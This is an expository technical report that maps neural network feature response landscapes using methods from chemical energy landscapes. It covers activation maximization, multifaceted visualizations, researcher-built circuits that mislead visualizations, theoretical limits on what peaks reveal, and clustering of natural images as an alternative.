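# Mapping the response landscapes of neural network features with methods from chemical energy landscapes

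## Features, preferred inputs and energy landscapes

A neural network for images passes each picture through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. Researchers who study the inside of such a network often pick one of these numbers and look for pictures that make it large. A standard search starts with random noise and gradually adjusts the pixels until the number stops rising. Researchers treat the final image as showing what that part of the network detects. But each run yields only one image, which can't fully represent a number that is high for several unrelated kinds of picture.

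Chemists have long worked with functions of this kind. The energy of a molecule depends on the positions of its atoms, and a large molecule has many stable arrangements, in which any small change raises the energy. Since the late 1990s, chemical physicists have described these energy functions by listing the stable arrangements, measuring the energy barriers between them, drawing the result as a tree, and checking whether the arrangements form one large group or several. These steps require only a function that assigns one number to every point in a space, and a part of a neural network provides such a function.

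### Features and activation maximization

A feature is a unit, a channel or a direction inside a network whose activation is a single number for each input. A unit, or neuron, is one entry in the output of one layer. A convolutional network slides each of its small filters over the whole image. A channel consists of all the units that share a filter, and adding or averaging their activations gives one number. A direction is a weighted combination of units. If a layer's output for the input x is the vector a(x), and v is a fixed vector of weights, the activation in that direction is the dot product v·a(x). *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, treats single units as the basis vectors of activation space, so both units and combinations of units can be described as directions.

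A feature has an activation f(x) at each input x. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, x is a list of 150,528 numbers. The feature's response landscape is the function f over all inputs in a stated space, and a peak is a local maximum of f. "Preferred input" is the usual name for an input at or near a peak, and it means only that the activation there is high.

Activation maximization changes an input step by step to search for a peak in a feature's activation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* as the optimization problem of finding the input that produces the highest activation among all inputs with a fixed norm ρ.

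x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. Only the input changes, by the rule

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here ∂f/∂x is the gradient, which gives how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter, and η is a small step size. The computer repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises f. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, rescaled the image to the average length of the training examples after every step, and stopped when the activation hardly rose any more. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies the same basic rule for 1,000 steps to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between them.

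For a unit in the first layer, the preferred input can be read from the weights. Suppose the input has two pixels and f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Among inputs of length 1, the highest activation is 5, at x = (0.6, 0.8), which is the weights (3, 4) scaled to length 1. This is the only peak, and every starting point leads to it except the exact opposite point, where the search has no direction to move in. In deeper layers the activation is no longer a linear function of the input, so there may be more than one peak. Erhan and colleagues tested for this with nine random starts per unit, on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts gave roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, and they concluded that the response appeared to have one mode. However, nine starts could easily miss a peak that only a small share of starting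 points lead to.

On larger networks the plain rule runs into a different difficulty. It tends to end in images full of fine, meaningless noise that nevertheless produce a strong activation. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty from the activation, as in the formula that *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives for the general method:

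x* = arg max [L(x) − λR(x)]

L is the quantity to raise, R is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less realistic, and λ sets the penalty's weight. *SALVE* (2025) applies such a search to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using units, only a few of which are active at once. Its penalty combines the sum of the squared pixel values with the total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Other researchers keep the image realistic by searching over the inputs of a generator, a network that turns a short code vector into an image. In that case, x is the code, and the activation is computed from the image it produces.

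### Potential energy surfaces

A potential energy surface is the energy of a molecule or cluster as a function of the positions of its atoms. Butane, a chain of four carbon atoms with hydrogens attached, shows the main ideas with a single coordinate, the angle of twist about the middle bond. The energy is lowest at 180°, where the ends of the chain point away from each other, and chemists set this minimum to zero. At ±60° the ends are closer together and the energy is about 0.9 kilocalories per mole. Between these angles the energy rises to about 3.5 at ±120° and about 5 at 0°, where the ends face each other directly.

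A minimum is an arrangement from which every small displacement raises the energy. Butane has three, at 180°, 60° and −60°. The basin of a minimum is the set of arrangements from which steepest descent leads to it. The border between the basins of 180° and 60° lies at 120°, so a butane molecule twisted to 130° relaxes to 180°, and one twisted to 110° relaxes to 60°.

The gradient is zero at saddle points as well as at minima, but at a saddle point the energy falls in some directions and rises in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, distinguishes the two. Its number of negative eigenvalues is the number of independent directions in which the surface curves downwards. A minimum normally has none. A transition state has exactly one, so chemists call it a saddle of index one. Butane at 120° is an example, because twisting it either way lowers the energy, while stretching a bond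 raises it.

The best path between two minima is the one whose highest point is lowest, and the barrier is the climb from the starting minimum to that point. The barrier from 180° to 60° is 3.5, and the barrier in the other direction is 3.5 − 0.9 = 2.6. The short path from 60° to −60° crosses the top at 0°, a climb of 4.1. The longer path through 180° never rises above 3.5, so the barrier between the two outer minima is 2.6.

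The same definitions apply when there is more than one coordinate. Ballard, Das and colleagues (2017), in *Perspective*, use a cluster of three atoms whose energy depends on the three distances between them. Its energy surface has four minima: an equilateral triangle, with energy −2.185 in units of the strength of the pair attraction, and three straight lines at −2.219, which differ only in which atom is in the middle. They ran 10,000 minimizations from random positions and counted how many reached each minimum. These counts sample the basins, but a minimum that is reached more often is not necessarily lower.

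The number of minima grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so a bare list of them would be useless for a protein. Chemists therefore study how the minima connect. They join them through their transition states into what *Multiscale frameworks for exploring protein energy landscapes*, a review of the methods, calls a kinetic transition network, and then look for funnels. A funnel is a group of basins with only small barriers on the way to the lowest-energy one, and large barriers separating the group from others. Röder and Wales (2022), in *The Energy Landscape Perspective*, expect one funnel for a protein that evolved to perform a single function, because the molecule can then fold quickly and reliably, and several funnels for a molecule with several functions. One of their examples is a protein on the surface of the influenza virus that changes shape during infection. Its landscape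 has two main funnels with a high barrier between them, one for the shape before the virus fuses with the cell and one for the shape after.

### From energy to activation

Chemists look for low energy and activation maximization looks for high activation, so the translation begins by changing a sign:

E(x) = −f(x) + R(x)

Here f is the activation of the feature and R is the penalty on unrealistic inputs, with any weight λ already included. A step downhill on E is therefore a step uphill on f − R, and when R is zero, this is the rule Erhan and colleagues used. The terms correspond as follows.

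| In chemistry | In a response landscape |
|---|---|
| positions of the atoms | pixel values, or the code given to a generator |
| potential energy | E(x), the penalty minus the activation |
| minimum | peak |
| basin of a minimum | all starting points from which a stated local search ends at the same peak |
| transition state | pass, the lowest point on the best path between two peaks |
| barrier | how far activation, less any penalty, must fall from a peak to reach the pass |
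| funnel | group of peaks with small barriers leading towards the highest of them |

A made-up feature with a single number as its input illustrates the translation. Let f(x) = x when x is positive and f(x) = −0.8x when x is negative, so that the activation grows in both directions. Without a penalty, it grows without limit and there is no peak. With the penalty R(x) = x²/2, f − R has two peaks, one at x = 1 with height 0.5 and one at x = −0.8 with height 0.32. The pass between them is at x = 0, where the height is 0, so the barriers are 0.5 and 0.32. With η = 0.5, a search from x = 0.2 moves to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 as it approaches the higher peak. A search from −0.2 moves to −0.5, −0.65 and −0.725 as it approaches the lower one. The two searches start close together but lead to different preferred inputs, and neither reveals the other peak.

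Hill, Nijkamp and Zhu (2018) use an energy of this form in *Building a Telescope to Look Into High-Dimensional Image Spaces*, where f is the output of a network and R is the squared length of the image divided by 2σ², with σ a constant. They point out that a network built from rectified linear units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, is linear within each of a vast number of regions. In a region where f(x) = b·x + a, the energy has its minimum at σ²b if that point lies inside the region. The made-up feature has two such regions, with b = 1 and b = −0.8, and both contain their minimum. In a real network, many regions do not contain theirs, and there are too many regions to check one by one.

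The most important part of the analogy is mathematically exact, because minima, basins and barriers have the same definitions whatever quantity the function represents. Both functions can also have a great many local optima. The definition of a pass needs a small change at creases such as x = 0 in the example, where the slope changes abruptly and the Hessian does not exist. The pass is still there, but one has to define it by the best path rather than by second derivatives.

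The physics carries over less well. Temperature gives chemists a scale for judging barriers. At room temperature the thermal energy is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole, which is why about three in ten butane molecules are in one of the two bent shapes at any moment, even though those shapes are 0.9 higher in energy. A feature has no thermal energy, so someone must choose a scale before a fall of 2 in its activation can be called large or small. Hill and colleagues divide their energy by a temperature T, but T is a setting of their sampling method, not a property they measured.

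A feature has no dynamics. A molecule moves by itself, and chemists use barriers to calculate how often it passes from one shape to another, whereas an image changes only when an algorithm changes it. *Physics-Inspired Interpretability Of Machine Learning Models* (Niroomand and Wales, 2023) makes a similar point about training networks, that transition states lose their physical meaning but still matter because they may determine which basin an optimizer falls into. For a feature, a barrier therefore describes the shape of the function. A high barrier means that every continuous path from one preferred input to the other crosses inputs with much lower activation.

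The third difficulty is the choice of coordinates. Atoms have positions in ordinary space, whereas an image can be described by its pixels, by the strengths of the waves that add up to it (its Fourier components), or by a generator's code. As *Feature Visualization* explains, searching in Fourier components instead of pixels leaves the minima where they are but can stretch or shrink their basins, and so change which one a search reaches. The heights of the passes also stay the same, provided that the new coordinates describe the same images without gaps or jumps. Using a generator is a more drastic change because it leaves out some images. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used the firing of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex to steer two generators at once. One recording site led to a brown curved surface with the first generator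 and to a bird-like creature on grass with the second, at similar firing rates. Any statement about a feature's peaks therefore has to specify the space of inputs.

### Three questions, and how far the work has gone

The landscape view makes concerns about feature visualizations more precise. A feature has one dominant preferred input if its landscape has a single funnel. Separate searches may then end at different peaks, but only small barriers separate them from the highest one. A feature has several preferred inputs if its landscape has at least two groups of high peaks and every path between them involves a large fall in activation. A single image misleads most clearly when it comes from one of several funnels and a reader assumes it represents the whole feature. An image from a lone funnel can also mislead if the peak lies far from any input the network would receive in use.

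Parts of the procedure already exist for related problems. Chemists and their collaborators have mapped the training loss, which is a network's error as a function of its weights. Ballard and colleagues mapped it for several small models, and *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) maps it for a very small one. Niroomand and Wales's title is the closest to the subject of this report, but they also map the training loss, and the "features" they identify are columns of the input data. *Energy landscape analysis based on the Ising model* (2024) describes how to draw the chemists' tree for patterns of activity in the human brain.

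Other work has looked at inputs rather than weights. Hill and colleagues mapped basins and barriers over images, for networks they had trained as energy functions, and remarked that earlier work on activation maximization had found only "a handful of local minima". Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for batches of images that all strongly activate one hidden unit while differing from each other as much as possible. This method samples regions of high activation but doesn't measure activation between them. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, studied sets of images with equal activation and found several separated peaks in the higher units of an image network.

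As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the whole procedure (listing the peaks, finding the barriers between them, building the tree and counting the funnels) to the hidden features of a trained network. This is hard to confirm because neuroscientists write of "tuning landscapes" where others write of activations or energies, and a relevant study could use any of these terms.

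## What a single preferred image leaves out

Mapping a feature's full landscape takes far more computing than producing one image, so the map is worth making only if the image can mislead in ways the map would correct. A single image can mislead in at least five ways, which are listed in the table. There, "facet" means one of several kinds of image that activate the same feature.

| How the image misleads | Would a map of peaks and barriers reveal it? |
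|---|---|
| The search found one peak and missed another | Yes, if the searches behind the map reach both |
| The image blends several facets | Partly. The pure facets may appear as peaks of their own, but a person has to recognize the blend |
| The peak lies far from any natural image | No, unless someone also measures how natural each peak is |
| The peak is one point on a broad ridge of equally good inputs | Yes, because the barriers along a ridge are zero or close to it |
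| The image says nothing about moderate activations | Hardly. The map gives moderate values only at the passes |

### Several peaks, or one

Erhan and colleagues, whose nine random starts per unit mostly ended in the same pattern, found that the search no longer converged to a single optimum when they moved from patches of 12 by 12 pixels to patches of 20 by 20. They attributed this to the greater complexity of the larger patches, and doubted that units in higher layers would still have a simple representation as images grew. For units with several optima, they suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or displaying them all. Averaging is risky because the result can fall between peaks, where the activation is low. For example, the made-up feature in the previous section has peaks at 1 and −0.8. Their average is 0.1, where the height is only 0.095, far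 below either peak.

Seven years later, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) obtained many different pictures from one unit by choosing the starting points more carefully. They used a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The procedure for an output unit, such as the one for bell peppers, is as follows.

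1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class.
2. Pass each one through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Reduce these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
4. Place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together.
5. Divide the points into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle.
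6. For each cluster, average the pixels of the 15 photographs nearest the centre.
7. Start activation maximization from this blurry average instead of from noise.

For a hidden unit, step 1 takes the 1,000 images that activate it most out of 50,000. The rest is nearly the same.

The images for the bell pepper unit showed single red peppers, groups of red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. Those for the grocery store unit showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen and his co-authors saw no clear differences between facets in the network's first two layers. From the third layer upwards the differences grew, from slight changes of rotation and colour to quite different objects.

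They suspected that a search from noise blends facets because different parts of the image develop towards different ones, so that a red pepper forms in one corner and a green one in another. Starting from the average of one facet made the colours and overall layout more natural, as this explanation predicts, but some images were still blends. The image for one hidden unit was something between a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that activated the unit most included both, along with whales and sharks. The clusters may have been impure, or the unit may respond to anything underwater. Two further visualization methods did not show which explanation was right.

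Their supplement contains the experiment closest to landscape mapping. They took two photographs from different clusters of one class, made eight intermediate images by mixing them in different proportions, and started a search from each. Most searches ended in one facet or the other rather than in a hybrid, as expected if a border between two basins crosses the line of mixed images. For one pair of photographs, showing stuffed peppers and cut-open peppers, the searches arrived at whole peppers instead, and the paper suggests that whole peppers may have a much larger basin. Searches from very different starting images can also converge. For one hidden unit, an average image of a white photocopier and one of a truck both turned into something like a yellow dog.

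These results show how narrow the 2009 report's conditions were more than they contradict it. The later work used different networks, larger images, and starting points that came from photographs. Random noise occupies a small and peculiar part of image space, so searches that start from noise will never find a peak whose basin lies entirely outside that part. But the ten facets have not been shown to be ten separate peaks. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand, left the true number of facets as an open question, and did not measure how far activation falls between one picture and another.

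That measurement matters because of ridges. For many tasks in computer vision, Goodfellow, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, describe the ideal feature as one that does not change with lighting or viewing angle. A feature of this kind has a whole continuum of equally good inputs. A feature with two inputs gives the simplest case:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − (r − 1)², where r = √(x₁² + x₂²)

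The activation is 1 everywhere on the circle of radius 1 and lower elsewhere. A search from (2, 0) ends at (1, 0), and one from (0, 3) ends at (0, 1). A hundred random starts would give a hundred different preferred inputs, which would look like a hundred peaks in a list. But the circle connects them all without any drop in activation, so the barriers between them are zero and the feature has a single preferred set. Red and green peppers might be connected in this way through orange ones, or a deep drop in activation might separate them. Only the barrier distinguishes these two cases, because the pictures look the same in both.

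### Peaks far from natural images

Listing more peaks does not help if they lie in a part of image space that the network never meets in use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this problem is as bad as it can be. They began with Inception-V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Take an output unit F that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to donuts. They trained a classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for any image that occurs during activation maximization, from the first noise to the finished picture. Three more units complete a circuit of six, with k a large constant:

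B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

Suppose D = 20, F = 30 and k = 100. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = 0, C = 30 and A = 30, the feather response. For an image from the optimizer, E = 0, so B = 20, C = 0 and A = 20, the donut response. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

They then used such circuits to scramble the visualizations of the entire output layer. The share of photographs that the network classified correctly fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%, and the share with the correct class among its five best guesses fell from 88.858% to 88.330%. The small loss comes from the classifier E, which was right on 99.49% of held-out test images.

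Another construction needs no classifier, because optimized images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added extra filters to a layer of ResNet-50, another convolutional network, with a bias so negative that their output stays at zero for every natural image. When a search raises the activation enough to overcome the bias, the extra filters switch on and determine the resulting image. All 512 units of the layer then produced nearly the same image, but the network's accuracy did not change.

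The silent filters add a tall peak in a region without photographs. A map would include this peak, probably as the highest, and neither its height nor its barriers would show that it is irrelevant. A map might work slightly better for the fooling circuit, because the response to feathers is still part of the landscape. Searches that start from photographs might find it, whereas searches that start from noise end at the donut.

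Both constructions require tampering with the network, so Geirhos and his co-authors also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. If the visualization for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat, in the middle layers as well as at the end. They compared the activations from pairs of images in each layer by rank correlation, which measures how similarly the units are ordered by activation for the two images. They scaled the result so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. Visualizations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the layers, and the scores rose only in the last third.

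The check covers the output units of one network and one visualization method. It can only count against a method, since a good score would not prove that the pictures are reliable. Even so, it makes the fooling circuit seem less like an isolated case. Geirhos and his co-authors recommend feature visualizations for exploring a network, not for confirming a claim about it.

To avoid unnatural pictures, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximizing the activation. The references are photographs of a class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most. Suppose a channel has the values 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the new image, and 2, 8 and 4 in a reference. The method pairs them by rank, so the targets are 8, 2 and 4, and the optimizer lowers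 the mean squared difference, which starts at (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.7. This loss discourages an image covered in repeated dog's eyes, because some of its channels have too many high values. For hidden units, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of its contribution to the unit, so that a picture of an animal's ears doesn't include the grass behind the animal.

The pictures are much easier to recognize. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of them to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO, a 2023 method that does maximize activation. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, classified 66.6% of them correctly, close to the 69.1% for real photographs and far above the 12.9% for MACO. Participants in a 58-person study also preferred them. However, the reference photographs for an output unit come from the class itself, so part of this success may come from the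 photographs and not from the network.

*VITAL* produces images closer to natural ones but does not solve the other problems. Görgün and colleagues average the sorted activations of all the reference images into one target, so a set that contains two facets still produces one image unless the user separates the facets first. Because the image no longer maximizes f, it may not be a peak of f, and a map of the feature's peaks may not include it.

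### What a complete map would leave undetermined

The constructions work because a maximum places few restrictions on the rest of a function. Suppose the input x is a number between 0 and 1, and two functions, P and Q, both rise from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1. P rises slowly to 0.1 at x = 0.9 and then steeply, while Q rises steeply to 0.9 at x = 0.1 and then slowly. At x = 0.5, P is about 0.06 and Q is about 0.94, but someone who knows only the two extremes has no basis for a better guess than 0.5 for either function.

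Geirhos and colleagues formalize this in a set of theorems. They consider a user who knows the locations and values of a function's minimum and maximum, and who uses any rule to predict f(x) elsewhere from them. Guessing the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Theorem 1 shows that, for a wide range of function classes, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every f in the class, there is another function f′ in the same class, with the same extremes in the same places, on which the rule errs by at least half the range. Theorem 2 gives a similar result for the easier task of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Further theorems cover the remaining classes.

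| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can the user tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| it is a neural network, trained or untrained | no | no |
| it is piecewise linear | no | no |
| it only rises or only falls | no | no |
| it is convex | no | no |
| its slope never exceeds a known limit | no | only if the limit is small |
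| it is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | no | no |
| it is linear plus a constant, with one input | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes |

P and Q are both piecewise linear and increasing, and a network with a few rectified linear units could compute either. Only P is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Knowing that a function is convex would rule out Q but would not help much, because even for convex functions no rule can exclude an error of a quarter of the range.

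The "no" for linear functions depends on the space of inputs. In the previous section, the inputs had length 1, so the weights of f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ could be read from its peak. Geirhos and his co-authors instead let each pixel vary between 0 and 1. With two pixels, the inputs form a square, on which 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 6x₁ + x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 7 at (1, 1). But at (1, 0) the first function gives 3 and the second gives 6, which are on opposite sides of the halfway value, 3.5.

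These results would still hold if we knew every peak and every pass. P and Q each have exactly one peak, at x = 1, and no passes, so their maps are identical even though their values at x = 0.5 could hardly differ more. *Don't trust your eyes* similarly notes that two simple functions can share the same five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently close to them.

The theorems rule out using a complete map to predict a feature's response to a given photograph, but not using it to decide whether the feature's preferred inputs are separate. Suppose the map shows two peaks of heights 10 and 9 and a pass between them at 3. Every path between the peaks must then fall to 3 or below, whatever the function does elsewhere. This does not follow from the maximum and minimum alone. The theorems are also worst-case results, which prove that a misleading f′ exists but not that training tends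 to produce one.

### Moderate activations

Most inputs to a feature in use are far from a peak. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) estimates how much of a unit's total effect in ResNet-50 comes from its strongest inputs. The 15 most activating images, the number that one well-known labelling method examines, account for only 0.258% of that effect on average, and the top 100 for 1.522%. Fifteen images are 0.03% of the set, so each contributes more than eight times as much as an average image.

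The kind of image that activates a unit can change with the strength of the activation. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes a method for labelling units automatically. Its labels suited images from the top 0.1% of activations, but images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label, even for the most interpretable units. This may be partly because the image collection contained few examples of any particular object. Labels for simple properties such as colour fit these wider sets of images better.

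Lower activations also affect the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that blocking lower ranges of activation in the last layer before classification changed the network's predictions about as much as blocking the highest range. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model whose known bias showed up in examples from the middle of the activation range but not in those with the highest activations.

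One response is to describe a feature by a distribution of images instead of by its peak. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose

q(x) = p(x) exp(βf(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the probability of the image x among natural images, β sets how heavily the feature's activation is weighted, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to p, as measured by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from p. Chemists use the same formula for the probability that a molecule is in a given arrangement, with the energy in place of −f and β as the inverse of temperature.

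To see what β does, suppose 98% of natural images give an activation of 0, 1.5% show a tennis court and give 2, and 0.5% show a tennis ball and give 4. With β = 1, courts make up about 8% of the new distribution and balls 20%. With β = 2, courts fall to 5% and balls rise to 89%. In the limit of large β, only balls remain, which corresponds to activation maximization.

Zhou and colleagues saw such a shift in a feature of DINOv3, a large vision network. They drew samples with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. At lower activations, the samples showed green surfaces with line markings. At higher activations, they consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. This is one illustrative feature, and the samples depend on the generator. But it shows why a map of peaks would be incomplete. If the images of green surfaces lie on a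 slope that rises all the way to the images with a ball, they have no peak of their own and the map will omit them.

### Clustering natural images as a cheaper method

Researchers call a feature polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit in an image network that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. A grocery-store unit differs only in that a person can see what connects its facets. Both kinds of feature may have several high peaks, so the landscape doesn't show which kind a feature is. As *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) points out, feature visualization was not designed to show several concepts at once.

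The usual way to find them is to follow Nguyen's procedure without its last steps. One collects the natural inputs that activate the feature most, clusters them, and looks at each cluster. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) does this with image patches in image networks. The patches that most strongly activated one channel split into two visibly different groups, of about 54% and 44%. Most units marked as polysemantic by the paper's index divided best into two or three clusters. This number was chosen with a score that compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so the minimum is two. Whether to split a unit at all is a separate decision. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies the same approach to text and reports several well-separated clusters among the segments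 that activate one unit of the language model Llama 3.1.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each feature of a language model five descriptions. The method gathers 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, sorts them into five clusters with k-means, and has another language model describe each cluster. To test a description, the researchers generate new text that fits it. The description's score is how often the feature responds more strongly to this text than to ordinary text, so chance is 0.5. For units of the language model GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier single-description method.

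Much of that gain comes from picking the best of five, since the average over all five was 0.65. The fair comparison is between the best of a feature's own five descriptions, which scored 0.85, and the best of five borrowed from other features, which scored 0.65. This still suggests that at least one description usually fits well, but it doesn't show that all five do, or that five is the right number.

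Many researchers hope to avoid the problem by studying the features of sparse autoencoders, which they train to separate concepts that share a unit. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate sets of generated images for 100 DINOv3 units and 100 DINOv3 features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. The ratings indicated a reasonably clear common theme for 28% of the units and 74% of the features. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports the opposite tendency for language models, where descriptions of ordinary units were more reliable than descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. The two studies used different networks and tests, so neither settles whether sparse features usually have a single peak.

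Clustering has two advantages over landscape mapping. Every example is natural, so the sanity check of Geirhos and his co-authors poses no problem. Clustering also takes less computing time per feature when one scan serves many features. Zhou's team needed 4,252 seconds to scan the ImageNet photographs for one feature, against 48 seconds for one MACO picture. But a single pass through a network gives the activations of all its units, so a scan that serves 10,000 features takes less than half a second for each. A hundred MACO searches for one feature would take 80 minutes, not counting the time needed to measure barriers.

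Clustering only the strongest images can miss some of what a feature responds to. If a feature reaches 10 for dogs and 6 for violins, and the collection has 2,000 dog photographs that score above 6, the 1,000 strongest images will contain no violins. The result is also sensitive to the cut-off. Very strong activations are rare, so most images above a high cut-off are only just above it, and a small change in the cut-off can add or remove many images. Clustering also cannot find kinds of images that the collection lacks. Tampering can affect it as well. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a less negative bias on their silent filters would make the strongest photographs misleading too.

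Clustering differs from a landscape map mainly in how it separates images. It uses the similarity between two images, usually measured by the activations of a whole layer, while a landscape map uses the barrier between them, which is how far one feature's activation falls between the two. A collection with many red peppers, many green ones and few in between will give two clusters even if the feature responds equally strongly to every shade. Conversely, two peaks may lie within one cluster because their images look alike. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the feature's activation on images between the two groups, and a collection of photographs may contain none.

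## Choosing the function and the space to map

A map of a feature's activation depends on four choices: which number to treat as the activation, which inputs to allow, what penalty or constraint to put on them, and how to measure the distance between two of them. For example, how far the activation falls between red peppers and green ones depends on which images count as lying between them. For images, changing any of the first three choices can change the number of peaks. Changing the distance measure leaves the peaks in place but can change which one a search reaches.

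### Which number to map

*Feature Visualization* distinguishes the activation of a unit at one position, the activations of its whole channel, the score of a class, and the probability that the network computes from the scores of all classes. These functions can peak in different places. With two classes whose scores are a and b, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)), so scores of 5 and 0 give the same probability, 0.993, as scores of 2 and −3. A search for high probability can therefore succeed by lowering b instead of raising a. *Feature Visualization* reports better-looking pictures from scores, but leaves open whether this is the reason or whether probabilities are harder to optimize.

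A map also depends on whether it uses activations from before or after the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. Suppose that before the ReLU a unit has peaks at 5, 3 and −1, and the pass between the two highest is at −4, so the barriers from those two peaks are 9 and 7. After the ReLU, the pass is at 0, the barriers are 5 and 3, and the third peak becomes part of a plateau at 0, where a search has no slope to follow. Later layers receive only the rectified values, so the smaller barriers are the relevant ones for the rest of the network, but searches work better on the values before the ReLU.

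A unit at one position depends only on its receptive field, the part of the image that feeds into it. Pixels outside the field can take any value without changing the activation, so every peak belongs to a huge flat region unless a penalty is added. Averaging the activation over all positions in the channel removes most of this freedom, but it gives higher values to images that repeat a pattern everywhere. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses such an average, over a grid of 64 by 64 positions, to visualize sparse-autoencoder features.

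Another option is a bounded function. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides the activation in a direction v by the length of the layer's output, which gives a(x)·v/‖a(x)‖. This can never exceed the length of v, and doubling every activation in the layer leaves it unchanged. Its peaks are images that activate v and little else, even if they activate v weakly. An unregularized search on this function still often ends in fine noise instead of a natural image.

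Whether ordinary units or sparse-autoencoder features work better can depend on the network. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* maximizes the sum of the six units that contributed most to a prediction, then checks whether the network assigns the resulting picture to the predicted class. For a vision transformer, it did so for 11% of pictures made with ordinary units and 99% of those made with sparse-autoencoder features. For ResNet-50, the rates were 92% with ordinary units and 83% with sparse-autoencoder features.

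### Activation in linear pieces

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on, and passes its number along, or off, and gives zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out what follows from this. With one hidden layer, the activation before any final ReLU is

f(x) = u·max(0, Wx + c) + d

where W and u hold weights, and c and d are constants. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. As long as no unit switches, f is linear plus a constant:

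f(x) = B·x + a, with B = WᵀDu and a = u·Dc + d

Further layers only multiply in more matrices of this kind. Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling also preserve the result, but a transformer's attention layers do not. The inputs that share an on-off pattern form a convex piece with flat sides. Across the whole input space, the borders of first-layer units are flat, while those of deeper units are what *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls "bent hyperplanes".

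Inside a piece where B is not zero, a small step εB raises the activation by ε‖B‖², so no point there can be a peak. *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden, 2022) proves more generally that peaks and passes can occur only at corners, where pieces meet, or on edges, faces and whole pieces where the activation is constant. There are finitely many of these, so groups of peaks can join at only finitely many heights.

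Constant pieces are common in random networks. In a random fully connected network with two inputs and three units in its first layer, the borders of the units are three lines that cut the plane into seven regions. Three units have eight possible on-off patterns, so the chance that some region has all three units off is 7/8. Every later activation is constant in that region.

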